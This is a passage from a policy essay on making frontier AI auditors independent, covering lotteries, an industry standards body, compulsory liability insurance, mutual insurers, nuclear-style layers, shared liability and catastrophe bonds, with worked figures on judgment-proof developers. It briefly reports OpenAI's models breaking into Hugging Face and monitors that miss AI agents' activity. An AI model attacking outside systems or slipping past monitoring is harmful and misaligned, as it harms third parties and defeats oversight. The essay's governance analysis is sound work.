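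Suppose the developer's chosen auditor reports that a monitor covers 99% of its AI agents' activity, and the assigned auditor finds that it covers only half. The regulator would investigate the difference, and an auditor that had acted in bad faith could lose its accreditation. The developer would gain little by picking a lenient auditor, because a stricter one might be checking the same monitor.

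Developers would pay all audit fees into a fund run by the regulator, which would pay the auditors. ARI would also make auditors rotate, restrict job moves between auditors and developers, and cap the share of an auditor's revenue that could come from one developer.

The cap would be hard to apply in such a small industry. With a cap of 25% and equal fees, an auditor with no other income would need at least four clients, which is nearly every frontier developer. ARI would adjust the cap to the size of the market, but a cap of 50% would let an auditor rely on two clients for half its income each. Developers would at least be unable to dismiss an assigned auditor, and the fund would stop them from withholding its fee.

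Having two auditors in each of five areas at each of five developers would also require 50 appointments. ARI accepts that a healthy market of private auditors may never develop, in which case the government would keep doing the examinations itself.

### Drawing lots

A lottery would stop both the developer and the government from picking a favourite. Researchers have tried random assignment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, and American lawmakers have considered taking the choice of credit-rating agency away from the banks that sell securities.

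A regulator could approve a list of auditors for frontier AI. For each developer, it would remove any auditor with a conflict of interest and draw one of the rest at random. That auditor would serve a fixed term, perhaps three years, for a fixed fee from a common fund. Tech Policy Press has published a proposal for such a fund, paid for by frontier companies. A fund works equally well with other ways of selecting auditors.

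Suppose five developers each need an auditor from an approved list of six, and they know that one of the six is lenient. If they could choose, all five might try to hire it. If a lottery assigned the auditors, each developer would have a one in six chance of getting the lenient one. That auditor would also lose its commercial reason to be lenient, because pleasing a client would not improve its chances in the next draw.

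The main drawback of a lottery is that it may pick an auditor without the right expertise. If only two of the six auditors know how to test for biological risks, a developer has a two in three chance of drawing one that doesn't. The regulator could hold a separate draw for each kind of risk, but the biology list would have only two names. A developer could befriend both, for instance by hinting at future jobs. If one had a conflict of interest, the other would get the job without a draw.

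A newly drawn auditor would also have to learn how the developer's systems work. Without that knowledge, METR's tester would probably have missed the hidden flaw in Anthropic's monitoring. Long terms would preserve this knowledge, as would letting the old auditor brief the new one. But long terms also give an auditor and a developer more time to grow close, so the best length is a compromise.

For now, a lottery is probably best used to choose a second auditor. The regulator could match the main auditor to the developer by expertise, then draw another from the list at random to recheck a few of the main auditor's findings. The second auditor would need to know less about the company as a whole, and the main auditor would not know in advance who would check its work.

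### A self-regulator like FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the American brokers' self-regulator, is funded by the industry and supervised by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In July 2026, Hassabis proposed a similar body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Its board would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives, and industry would provide most of its money.

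Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test for dangerous abilities, including hacking, help with biological weapons and deception. If the tests proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. The body would eventually write its own secret tests, so that developers could not train their models to pass. It would also encourage outside auditors, though Hassabis does not say who would assign them.

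Microsoft's Satya Nadella quickly supported the idea, and Sam Altman called it "thoughtful" (Fortune, 2026). The White House considered a version of it, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Mark Zuckerberg had reportedly advised Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI then went ahead without the government, and OpenAI confirmed in mid-September that the three were working together on a standards body (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)). They have tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by early 2027. Stan (2026) says in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that it would set standards for tests before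 release and for reporting accidents, and certify outside auditors. It does not seem to have launched by early December, and the auditors that the six companies promised the White House this month are still ones they hire themselves.

According to 李's Chinese-language summary of the talks, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the working group had not decided whether the new authority would test models itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI. Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round of assessments. The possible scientific advisers included METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, though the group had not yet approached everyone on its list. If Barnes took the job, she would advise a body that might have to certify METR.

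The danger is that the companies would control their own regulator. If three developers paid equal shares, any of them could threaten to leave and take a third of the budget. They might also agree on easy standards, or on standards that suit large companies and keep smaller rivals out. Members of a standards body would have less reason to be strict than members of a mutual insurer, who would have to pay for one another's accidents. To limit industry control, FINRA has more public governors than industry ones. Nguyen and colleagues say that critics still worry that public governors will acquire industry ties and lose sight of the public interest.

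Nguyen and colleagues propose using only money from outside the industry to pay for writing the standards. Developers would pay for shared testing equipment and software, and institutions with a record of public service, such as CDT and the research organisation RAND, would evaluate the models. Each developer would promise money and access together for several years, so that it could not quietly withdraw either. This would make the body much harder to capture, but someone would have to find the outside money, and the developers would have to agree to give up control.

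Cooperation between rivals also carries a legal risk. Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust law may deter developers from testing models together, even when joint testing would clearly make the models safer. The slowdown that Hassabis suggests the body could coordinate would probably attract particular antitrust scrutiny, since competitors who agree to delay their products can look like a cartel.

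Government backing would help with this and give the body some authority. Brokers who deal with the American public generally have to join FINRA, and the SEC reviews its rules. The planned AI authority has no government supervisor and no legal power to make anyone join, so a developer that disliked its auditor could leave.

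## Putting an insurer in the auditor's place

Having a lottery or a government office choose the auditor could remove the auditor's reason to please the developer, but the auditor would still lose little by being wrong. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), Gabriel Weil proposes that the law require frontier developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would assess the developer's safety and, if it misjudged the risk, would lose a great deal of money paying for the harm.

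### How it would work

Under Weil's plan, a developer would have no shield from liability for the harm it causes and would have to buy at least a minimum amount of insurance. An insurer would lose money on claims if it charged too little and lose the developer's business if it charged too much. Weil concludes that competition would push insurers toward accurate pricing, rather than toward the leniency it encourages in hired auditors.

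The insurer would need people who understand frontier models, and could either employ the same specialists as an independent verification organisation (IVO) or hire an outside evaluation firm. The evaluators would do much the same work as before, but for a client that wants to know about any problems before it agrees to insure the developer.

If an insurer found that a developer's monitor missed half of what the developer's AI agents did, it could refuse coverage. It could also quote a premium of $30 million for the company as it stands, or $20 million if the developer repaired the monitor within 60 days (invented figures). Weil expects insurers to keep checking after they sell a policy, because their money stays at risk until the policy ends. A blog post from the Institute for Law & AI, where Weil is a fellow, adds that an insurer whose customers have fewer accidents can cut its premiums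 and win more business.

A developer that ignored its insurer could lose the cover it legally needs. IVOs have no such power under the FRONTIER Act, which sets no fine for a developer that ignores its IVO's recommendations.

The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims and followed ordinary rules of conduct. Weil argues that officials could do this without judging which models are safe. He thinks licensing verifiers lacks this advantage, because a government that knew enough to police them would hardly need them.

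Policies would last a year and cover the whole company, so the insurer wouldn't have to write a new one for each model. The insurer would reassess the company after certain changes, such as a new frontier training run, a decision to let people download a model's weights, or abilities beyond those it had evaluated. Weil compares this to workers' compensation insurance, where the insurer bases the premium on an estimate of the year's payroll and corrects it afterwards. Payroll is easy to count, but an insurer would learn that a model had gained a dangerous ability only if someone kept testing the model, so the insurer would need access all year.

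Weil limits the plan to harms that private insurers could actually pay for, and would deal with larger catastrophes by other means.

### Electrical fires and car crashes

Supporters of licensed auditors often cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a private body that has certified products for more than a century and takes fees from the manufacturers whose products it tests. Weil thinks UL's history supports the case for insurance. By his account, UL began in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau and earned its reputation while it answered to the fire insurers who backed it. They needed honest assessments of a new technology because they paid when buildings burned down.

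According to Weil, UL still works even though manufacturers now pay it, because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might hurt. Buyers want a safe toaster, so the manufacturer wants a certificate that buyers trust. But frontier AI often endangers people who never bought it. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, for instance, the victim was another company, and the models were not yet on sale.

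The economist Steven Shavell drew the same distinction in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem* (2005), which argues that requirements to carry insurance tend to be undesirable when a firm can harm only its own customers. Customers consider the danger when they decide what to buy, so a safer firm can charge more, but strangers have no such influence. Frontier AI can harm both groups. A bank that uses an AI agent to handle payments has good reason to ask whether the agent is safe, but much less reason to ask whether the developer's unreleased models might attack a hospital.

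Weil's second precedent is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which rates cars partly on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians. Nearly every American state requires car owners to carry insurance for the harm they cause to others. Insurers pay those claims, so they fund the institute and want its ratings to be accurate.

The IIHS is a good example of assessment paid for by insurers, but the car manufacturers it assesses do not choose it, pay it or buy the policies that fund it. Under Weil's plan, the developer would choose and pay the insurer that assessed it. A single testing body funded jointly by all the insurers would be closer to the IIHS, since a developer could not escape its findings by changing insurer.

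### The same idea in accounting

Joshua Ronen, an accounting professor at New York University, proposed putting insurers in charge of company audits in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Ronen (2006), in *A proposed corporate governance reform*, calls the scheme financial statement insurance. It would protect shareholders against losses from false or misleading accounts, and would work like this:

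1. A company asks insurers for proposals. Each insurer sends experts to examine the company's controls, how it pays its managers, and whether its results have surprised investors before.
2. The insurers offer cover at a price, and shareholders vote on whether to take it.
3. The company publishes the amount of cover and the premium.
4. The insurer appoints and pays the auditor. If the auditor has reservations about the accounts, the insurer withdraws the cover or renegotiates it.
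5. If the accounts later turn out to be misleading, the insurer compensates shareholders up to the limit of the policy.

Publishing the premium would give managers a reason to improve their accounts. If two similar companies each bought $100 million of cover, one for $1 million and the other for $3 million, investors could see that an insurer with money at stake trusted the second company's accounts less. Published premiums could give AI developers the same kind of reason to improve safety, as long as the policies were similar enough to compare.

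Ronen would let the company pick its auditor from the insurer's approved list, because the company may know best what expertise the job requires. He expects the auditor to stay loyal to the insurer, which pays it and could take away its work at many other companies. That threat would be weaker in frontier AI, because there are only about five developers and an insurer might have just one or two audits to offer.

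Mainelli and Ronen (2006) report in *Put your money where your audit is* that the idea featured in Elizabeth Dole's successful campaign for the US Senate and later reached the Senate Banking Committee. In Britain, Mainelli met reactions such as "too complex for our market". He thought a stock exchange could simply require companies to have the insurance before listing their shares.

Congress instead passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the rules on auditors' independence but let companies keep hiring their own auditors. In *Corporate Audits and How to Fix Them* (2010), Ronen still considered this arrangement the basic flaw. *Financial Statements Insurance* (2013), which he published with Alex Dontoh and Bharat Sarath, presented a formal model of the insurance as an alternative or supplement to the Act.

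*Choosing Gatekeepers*, a 2004 analysis by Cunningham, a law professor at Boston College, favoured an experiment in which companies could choose the insurance if their investors agreed. Congress would have had to change the federal law that required a traditional audit. Somebody would also have had to fit the states' regulation of insurance together with the federal government's regulation of share sales. Cunningham was least sure about how to keep the insurers solvent once the whole system of company reporting depended on them.

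By 2014 no insurer had voluntarily offered financial statement insurance, according to a passage from The Economist in NYU Stern's *Prof. Joshua Ronen on accounting reform*. The magazine called the idea the most elegant solution but thought it might need new regulation. The most likely reason for the lack of interest is that managers would have had to buy a product that made their own auditor stricter. Requiring AI developers to buy insurance would remove that obstacle. Financial statement insurance has been designed in detail, but nobody has tested whether an auditor hired by an insurer would do better work.

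### Why a developer takes too little care

A developer that could not pay for the worst harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out the mathematics. Let *x* be what a developer spends on care, *p(x)* the yearly chance of an accident at that level of spending, *H* the harm an accident would do, and *A* the assets that a court could take. Society wants to keep the total cost of care and accidents as low as possible:

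*x + p(x) · H*

The developer cannot lose more than it has, so a developer that looks only at its own costs minimises this instead:

*x + p(x) · min(H, A)*

Here min(*H*, *A*) is the smaller of *H* and *A*. If *A* is at least as large as *H*, the two formulas are the same and the developer's interests match society's. If *A* is smaller, the developer ignores the part of the harm it could not pay for.

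Suppose a developer could cause a $100 billion disaster, after which it would have only $20 billion left to compensate victims. By spending $300 million a year on precautions, it could cut the chance of the disaster from 1% to 0.5%. This would reduce society's expected loss by $500 million, from $1 billion to $500 million, so the precautions would be worth the money. But the developer's own expected loss would fall by only $100 million, from $200 million to $100 million, so it would not take them.

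Now suppose the law makes the developer buy $60 billion of cover on top of its own $20 billion, so that $80 billion is available to pay claims. If the premium matches the risk, taking care cuts the premium from $600 million to $300 million. The developer also saves $100 million on its own assets, as before. The total saving is $400 million, which is enough to cover the cost of the care.

| Who would take the decision, and on what terms | Expected yearly loss without care | With care | Saving | Worth $300 million? |
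| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Society | $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million | Yes |
| Developer without insurance | $200 million | $100 million | $100 million | No |
| Developer with $60 billion of cover, premium reflects care | $800 million | $400 million | $400 million | Yes |
| Same cover, premium ignores care | $800 million | $700 million | $100 million | No |
| Same cover, but courts never hold developers liable | $0 | $0 | $0 | No |

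The rows for insured developers include the premium. They leave out the insurer's costs and profit, and the small amount by which paying the premium reduces the developer's assets.

This developer would never buy the cover voluntarily. Its owners would lose their $20 billion in a disaster with or without a policy, so the $600 million premium would protect only the victims. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 might cause $100,000 of harm, so seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for losses that this person would never bear. Weil makes the same point about AI developers, and it is his main reason for making the insurance compulsory.

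The size of the minimum also matters. In the example, care pays only if at least $60 billion stands behind the developer's liability, because 0.5% of $60 billion is $300 million. If the government required just $10 billion of cover, the total would be $30 billion and the saving $150 million, so the developer would pay for the insurance and still skip the care. Shavell shows that a minimum larger than the possible harm would instead make people spend too much on care. Weil is right that officials would not have to judge individual models, but to choose the minimum they would need a fair idea of how much harm frontier AI could do and what it would cost to prevent.

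These calculations assume strict liability, where the developer pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. That gives it a stronger reason to be careful, because enough care removes the liability. If a court would treat the $300 million of care as the reasonable minimum, spending that much would free the developer from liability for the whole 1% risk. The money would then be worth spending once the developer had $30 billion at stake, instead of $60 billion. But this works only if the court can tell, after a disaster, what the developer should have done and whether the developer did it.

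### When the insurer cannot see the care

An insurer that could not tell careful developers from careless ones would charge both the same. In the example, the developer would pay $600 million either way, so its only reward for taking care would be the original $100 million. The insurance requirement would only create a fund for victims.

Moral hazard could also make the developer less careful than it would be without insurance. Shavell describes an electricity company worth $200 million that has to carry $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. If the insurer cannot tell how well the company trains its operators, the company has less reason to train them than if its own $200 million were at risk.

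Weil would avoid the worst of this by making developers bear part of each loss. They would keep some incentive to be careful, but the insurer would still have to observe that care before rewarding it. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that insurers of businesses that use AI generally cannot tell which models those businesses run or whether their claimed controls exist. A frontier developer would be harder to inspect than most of these businesses, though an insurer could make access a condition of cover.

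Such an insurer would need evaluators with inside access. An underwriter relying on a questionnaire would have missed the hidden flaw that METR's tester found in Anthropic's monitoring, and might have given Anthropic a discount for having the monitor. So audits would still be needed, and the insurer would be the auditor's client.

Shavell suggests that a minimum asset requirement may work better if insurers cannot observe well enough how much care a company takes. The government could bar a company from frontier development unless it had, say, $60 billion that a court could take. In the worked example, the risk of losing its own money would give the developer a reason to take care, without any inspection. But this would tie up an enormous amount of capital, exclude poorer companies, and bring in no outside assessor who might notice a danger the developer had missed.

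### Cover without liability

A duty to buy insurance does nothing if nobody can win a claim. Weil and Arnold (2025) raised this objection in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, which suggested that insurance could make companies bear the costs of their risks. They argued that an insurer bases its premiums on the claims it expects to pay, which may be much smaller than the harm it expects its customer to cause. Gaps in the law, a liability shield, a federal ban on state lawsuits or weak enforcement could all keep claims low.

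If victims had a one in four chance of winning in court, the $400 million saving in the worked example would shrink to $100 million, and the developer would again skip the care. If victims had no chance, the insurer could sell $60 billion of cover for almost nothing. The developer would comply fully with the law, and neither company would have a financial reason to prevent the accident.

Weil's plan therefore depends on liability law, which he thinks needs to change. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he said that the current system does not necessarily give developers the right incentives but could with some changes. Requiring insurance without making those changes would add paperwork and bring little of the plan's benefit.

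### The developer would choose its insurer too

Weil's main complaint about IVOs is that developers would choose and pay them, but developers would also choose and pay their insurers. Weil does not address this directly, and comes closest in arguing that an insurer that is too lenient has to pay the resulting claims, while an IVO gets its fee whether or not the model it approved causes a disaster.

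This is an advantage, but the developer still chooses who assesses it. Imagine that a developer's true expected loss is $100 million a year and that five honest insurers estimate it at $60 million, $90 million, $100 million, $110 million and $140 million. Their average is right, but the developer buys the cheapest policy, from the insurer that estimated $60 million, so the most optimistic insurer becomes its safety assessor. Experienced insurers add a margin for this danger, but the developer will still tend to end up with the insurer that worries least. Insurers could also compete by asking for fewer inspections and repairs, which would be harder for outsiders to notice than a low price.

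The size of the problem depends on how much the insurers' estimates differ, and for frontier AI they could differ widely. Weil and Arnold themselves rejected a tax on AI risk in 2025 because nobody could measure the risk in advance, yet an insurer has to estimate the same risk. Weil now answers that an insurer doesn't need the exact probability, only a price at which it is willing to provide cover, and that it can charge more where the evidence is thin. He calls the extra charge a tax on opacity, since a developer could lower it by giving the insurer more information. That would work if all the insurers were similarly cautious, but a developer could avoid disclosing more by buying from an insurer that was less cautious than the others.

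The remedies for auditor shopping could also work with insurers. A regulator could assign the evaluator that each insurer uses, or require several insurers to share every policy so that one insurer with an optimistic view of the risk could not set the terms alone. Weil's essay proposes neither, though both would fit his plan.

### One claim in 200 years

An insurer learns from its mistakes when it has to pay for them, but claims for the $100 billion accident would be rare. A developer with a yearly risk of 0.5% would cause such an accident about once in 200 years. Suppose a careful underwriter covers that developer, and a careless one charges the same price to cover a developer with a 1% risk. The careful underwriter has a 95% chance of going ten years without a claim, and the careless one has a 90% chance. After ten years, both would probably have had no claims, but the careless one would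 have spent less on evaluators, and its managers might have retired with ten annual bonuses.

The insurer's shareholders have more reason to worry than its managers do, but they can lose only what they have invested, so Shavell's formula applies to insurers too. If an insurer with $5 billion sold $60 billion of cover against a 1% annual risk, its own expected loss would be only $50 million a year. It could attract developers by charging $100 million a year for a policy that should cost $600 million, and it would still expect a profit, even though a claim for the full amount would bankrupt it.

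Weil recognises this danger, and wants insurers to hold enough capital for the losses they cover. That makes the solvency check very important, and it might not be simple. Officials could make the insurer set aside the full $60 billion, which would make the cover very expensive. Or they could accept less on the grounds that a claim is unlikely, but then they would have to judge for themselves how likely it is, which the plan was supposed to leave to insurers.

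Weil's better answer is that smaller accidents happen more often, and that the measures that prevent them largely prevent the big ones too. His examples are better security against model theft, stronger containment during tests and closer monitoring of AI agents. An insurer that had to pay for a break-in like the one at Hugging Face every year or two would soon learn to check a developer's containment. The argument is persuasive for models that escape or attack computer systems. It is less persuasive for a filter that stops a model from helping to build a biological weapon. Such a filter might prevent no ordinary claims, so an insurer could never tell from its claims record whether the filter worked.

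### Smaller developers

Premiums could keep some companies out of frontier AI. Weil replies that an industry that raises tens of billions of dollars for computing power can afford them. If a company has to slow down because it cannot pay the premium for its plans, he thinks the system is working as it should.

He is right if the premium matches the risk and the company can keep the benefits of its work or borrow against them. A company that expects a model to earn $40 million and do $15 million of harm should be able to find an investor to pay the premium. Shavell points out that this reasoning fails when the benefits are not money or come too late to pay for the insurance. A nonprofit that gave away a useful medical model might do far more good than harm and still be unable to afford cover. The fixed cost of an assessment, like that of an audit, would also burden small developers most.

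Weil would add the insurance requirement to the FRONTIER Act, which requires only the very largest developers to hire an IVO. If the insurance duty used the same thresholds, it would exempt small companies. Those with the least money are the most judgment-proof, so Shavell's argument applies to them most strongly. King suggests a test based on what a model can do, which would cover a poor company with a dangerous model but make it harder for that company to compete.

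### Making insurers show their work

Weil concedes that an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor when a loss would exceed the insurer's capital. He would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones, and have public officials monitor the dangers that premiums do not reflect. He notes that American insurers already file their prices and policy terms with state regulators.

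Publishing insurers' assessments would help with several of the objections. Officials could compare the assessments of different insurers, ask why one saw so much less risk than the others, and notice if it had stopped inspecting. The public would also learn something from them. But published assessments would need redactions for the same reasons audit reports do, and developers would also be tempted to redact too much.

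Disclosure could also give the insurer a reason to understate problems in its published assessments. If an assessment recorded that a developer's monitor missed half of its agents' activity, a future victim could use it in court, and the insurer would have to pay the damages. The insurer would gain by having the monitor repaired without disclosing the flaw, which is good for safety but not for anyone who relies on the published assessment. Liability for false assessments is supposed to counter this incentive.

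That liability would work better for facts than for estimates. A court can find out whether a monitor covered 99% of the activity, but it cannot easily show that a risk estimate of 0.5% was false, because an accident can happen when the risk is 0.5% and a year without one is likely even when the risk is 5%. An insurer could therefore report every fact correctly and still choose the most optimistic probability those facts allowed. It would also have to pay the penalty before a disaster, because it could not pay afterwards if it were bankrupt.

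Weil says that connecting insurance to the FRONTIER Act would take only an amendment. The amendment would have to be fairly large, because Congress would have to exclude insurers from the bill's immunity for licensed verifiers before it could hold insurers liable for false assessments.

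## Losses too large for one insurer

Compulsory insurance works less well for losses larger than the insurer's capital, because the insurer has no more to lose from the part it cannot pay than a hired auditor does. Suppose an insurer has $5 billion in capital, and extra testing that costs $20 million a year would cut the yearly chance of an accident from 0.2% to 0.1%. The testing would save the insurer an average of $5 million a year whether the accident did $5 billion or $500 billion of harm, so the insurer would not pay for it. But if the accident would do $500 billion of harm, the testing would be worth $500 million a year to society. A policy limit has the same effect, because an insurer that covers at most $2 billion loses nothing more when the harm exceeds that amount.

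*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report on AI insurance, predicts that covering society-wide disasters will require new institutions, such as an insurer owned by the developers, catastrophe bonds and government backstops. The table compares these with other proposals. Its last column concerns a catastrophe that would leave no court to award damages.

| Design | Who assesses the risk | Who loses money if they underestimate it | What it does about a catastrophe no court survives |
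| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mutual insurer | The mutual's own experts | The developers that own it | Nothing directly |
| Nuclear-style layers | Private insurers | Insurers, then every operator | Nothing directly |
| Shared liability | Rival developers, with a formula for their shares | Rival developers | Nothing directly |
| Catastrophe bonds | An independent safety index, and investors | Investors | Nothing directly |
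| Terrorism-style backstop | Private insurers | Insurers in part, then taxpayers | Nothing directly |
| Government insurer | Experts who answer a regular survey | Taxpayers | Charges developers in advance |
| Near-miss damages | Judges and juries | The public | Charges developers after smaller accidents |

The first five might still make such a catastrophe less likely, if the precautions that prevent smaller disasters also prevent the worst one. But none of them makes a developer pay for the extra risk.

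### An insurer that the developers own

A mutual insurer belongs to its customers, who share one another's losses. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) proposes one for frontier AI developers. It would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's accidents, and pool safety research.

All three have worked for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which develops standards, audits and risk models for insuring AI and would probably gain business from compulsory insurance. An earlier article by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, disclosed that Kvist, who co-founded the company with Dattani, used to work at Anthropic.

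If five developers shared a $2 billion claim equally, the four that had done nothing wrong would each lose $400 million, so developers would want strict standards for one another.

The case for peer review is that courts are slow, and most lawsuits end in a settlement drafted by lawyers, without experts investigating what went wrong. A mutual could make a full investigation a condition of cover. Its investigators could choose their own questions, whereas OpenAI decided which questions METR could answer after the break-in at Hugging Face.

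Pooled research would help with safety tools that no developer has enough reason to build alone. Suppose a better sandbox would cost $30 million to develop and would cut expected losses by $10 million a year for each of five developers. A developer that built it alone would spend $30 million to save $10 million in the first year, while the mutual would spend the same amount to save its five members a total of $50 million.

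A voluntary mutual would probably attract few members, so Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, proposes making insurance a legal requirement. Each of the few leading developers would have to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for specific catastrophes that insurers normally exclude, including biological attacks and failures of critical infrastructure.

Ordinary insurers would be unlikely to sell that much. Based on conversations with them, Trout expects that a few might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover, at an annual premium of 6–10% of the limit, but that the market would fail much above $500 million. *The coverage gap* reports that Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon thought insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from a single company.

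Trout wants to use this shortage to push developers into forming a mutual. If they failed to agree, the government would make insurers set up a joint pool and sell the cover through it. He expects the pool to invest less in preventing accidents than a mutual would, and to charge more, because a mutual returns its surplus to its members.

Even so, $2 billion would pay for only 2% of a $100 billion disaster, so the mutual would not have enough capital to cover very large losses. With $2 billion, its main advantages over an ordinary insurer are that its members understand the technology and have a reason to watch one another.

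### Who would control the mutual

In most mutuals the policyholders elect the board, and the board appoints the managers. If five developers had one vote each, any three could remove a manager they considered too strict. If votes depended on premiums, the riskiest developer might have the most votes, since it would pay the highest premium. The assessor would again be working for the companies it assessed, although no single developer could dismiss it.

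A board with a majority of independent directors would help. Trout would also require the mutual to have a high rating for financial strength, such as an A from AM Best, so that members could not easily push it into selling cover too cheaply. He suggests that developers lend the mutual their engineers, as nuclear companies do with similar bodies. This would give the mutual scarce expertise, but the engineers would see rivals' secrets and later return to their old employers.

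Members could also collude to keep safety standards low. Under a negligence rule, courts tend to judge a company's precautions by what is normal in its industry. If every developer took the same weak precautions, victims would struggle to prove negligence, and the mutual would pay fewer claims. Trout acknowledges that an insurer with a monopoly might even oppose higher standards for this reason. He proposes strict liability, under which industry norms would not matter.

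Members could also use the mutual to keep out competitors. If the law required insurance and only the mutual sold it, a newcomer that the members rejected could not legally develop frontier models. *Governing AI Without Agencies* identifies antitrust law as the main legal constraint on this kind of industry self-regulation. American insurers have a partial exemption from antitrust law, but it does not extend to boycotts. Congress could also require the mutual to accept any developer that met published standards, and give rejected developers a right of appeal to an insurance regulator.

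Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement with a captive, an insurer that covers only the company that owns it. Large companies often have captives, and he expects Google and Microsoft to use theirs if the law allows it. A developer that paid premiums to its captive would only be moving money within its own corporate group. The captive would have no reason to doubt its parent's optimism about safety, and no rival would have money at stake. If the largest developers insured themselves this way, the others would have too few partners to form a mutual.

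### How America insures nuclear reactors

Trout's main precedent is nuclear power. In the industry's early years, insurers would not cover power plants, and most utilities would not build them without cover. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The Act has changed since then, and it now works in layers:

1. The operator of each large nuclear site buys $500 million of private liability cover.
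2. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all the country's large reactors pay a retrospective charge, whoever caused the accident. The charge is up to about $158 million per reactor, in instalments of no more than about $25 million a year. With about 95 reactors, this would raise about $15 billion.
3. The two layers together come to roughly $16 billion, and the Act caps the industry's liability there. Congress would have to decide how to compensate any remaining victims.

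The second layer has never paid out. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the worst at an American nuclear power plant, claims and legal costs came to about $71 million, which the first layer easily covered.

The first layer comes from American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of private insurers. ANI employs nuclear engineers and regularly inspects the sites it insures. Its guidelines address, for example, radioactive leaks beyond the site and the radiation records an operator needs to keep, since both matter when neighbours or workers sue. The inspectors give each plant an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to its premium. Trout reports that this factor correlates with the government nuclear regulator's findings and with a mostly private safety index from the industry's own safety institute.

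The insurers also seem to have judged the overall risk better than the government did. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operating one reactor. A 1975 government report had estimated once in 20,000 years. A 1992 analysis of actual accidents found that the insurers' figure was closer to the truth. Part of the gap may have been the margin that insurers add when they are unsure, but overestimating the risk is safer than underestimating it, as the government did.

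The nuclear precedent is a limited model for AI. Nuclear companies have a mutual, but it insures their own plants and lost output, while ANI, which covers harm to outsiders, is not a mutual. Private insurers have also not taken on much more risk despite decades of profitable business. After inflation, ANI's maximum cover is not substantially higher than in 1957.

The retrospective charge would also be much larger in such a small industry. Raising $15 billion from five developers would require each to promise $3 billion. If the developer that caused the accident went bankrupt, the other four would owe $3.75 billion each, just as investors were losing confidence in all of them.

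### Making rivals pay for the excess

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when a developer causes more damage than it can pay for, all the others must pay the rest. Developers would not have to buy insurance first. Friedman models this on the state funds that pay an insurer's customers when the insurer fails.

If a developer with $20 billion caused a $60 billion disaster, it would pay everything it had, and its rivals would divide the other $40 billion. A rival with a 40% share would owe $16 billion, so it would have a strong reason to find out beforehand what the first developer was doing. Friedman expects rivals to negotiate safety agreements, insist on outside audits, share tools for controlling AI, or set up a mutual insurer. He thinks genuine safety agreements would probably be legal under antitrust law, but he would write an exemption into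 the statute to remove any doubt.

A formula would set each developer's share according to its riskiness, using figures such as its computing power, model size and AI revenue. These are easy to check, but they measure how large a developer is better than how careful it is. A large developer with excellent monitoring could owe more than a smaller one with none. The formula would discourage growth, and any reward for better safeguards would have to come from the pressure that rival developers put on one another.

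A developer might be more reckless if its rivals had to pay for harm it caused, a problem known as moral hazard. Friedman answers that rivals would pay only after the developer had run out of money, so it would lose as much as it does now. He adds that victims already bear the costs a developer can't cover, and they can do much less than rivals to make it act responsibly.

However, he is not sure that a developer should have to go bankrupt before its rivals pay, because its staff and models might then end up with a less careful company. He would consider making rivals pay earlier, perhaps as loans that the responsible developer had to repay. This would weaken his answer about moral hazard, because the developer could survive a disaster that would otherwise ruin it. A large enough disaster would also cost more than all the developers together could pay.

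### Selling the risk to investors

Catastrophe bonds raise money from investors outside the AI and insurance industries. Insurers already use them for hurricanes and earthquakes. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes that AI developers issue them too. Weil is the legal scholar who wants to make liability insurance compulsory.

Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, which would keep it in safe assets. The developer would pay them a high return each year. If a defined catastrophe happened, some or all of the money would be used for compensation and the investors would lose it. Otherwise they would get it back when the bond ended. The money would be available even if a disaster bankrupted the whole AI industry, which neither a retrospective charge nor shared liability can guarantee.

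The developer's payments would depend on an independent index of its safety. Reti and Weil compare the index to a credit rating and think it could draw on the work of evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. If the index were too lenient, investors would lose money but the people who compiled it would not. Investors might therefore demand a stricter index, but someone would still have to choose and pay the compilers.

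Deciding when the bond should pay is difficult. Reti and Weil consider three kinds of trigger:

- A court awards damages. This is accurate, but victims could wait years for the money.
- A measurable event happens, such as an AI gaining access to more than a set amount of resources. This is fast, but nobody knows which events reliably indicate a catastrophe.
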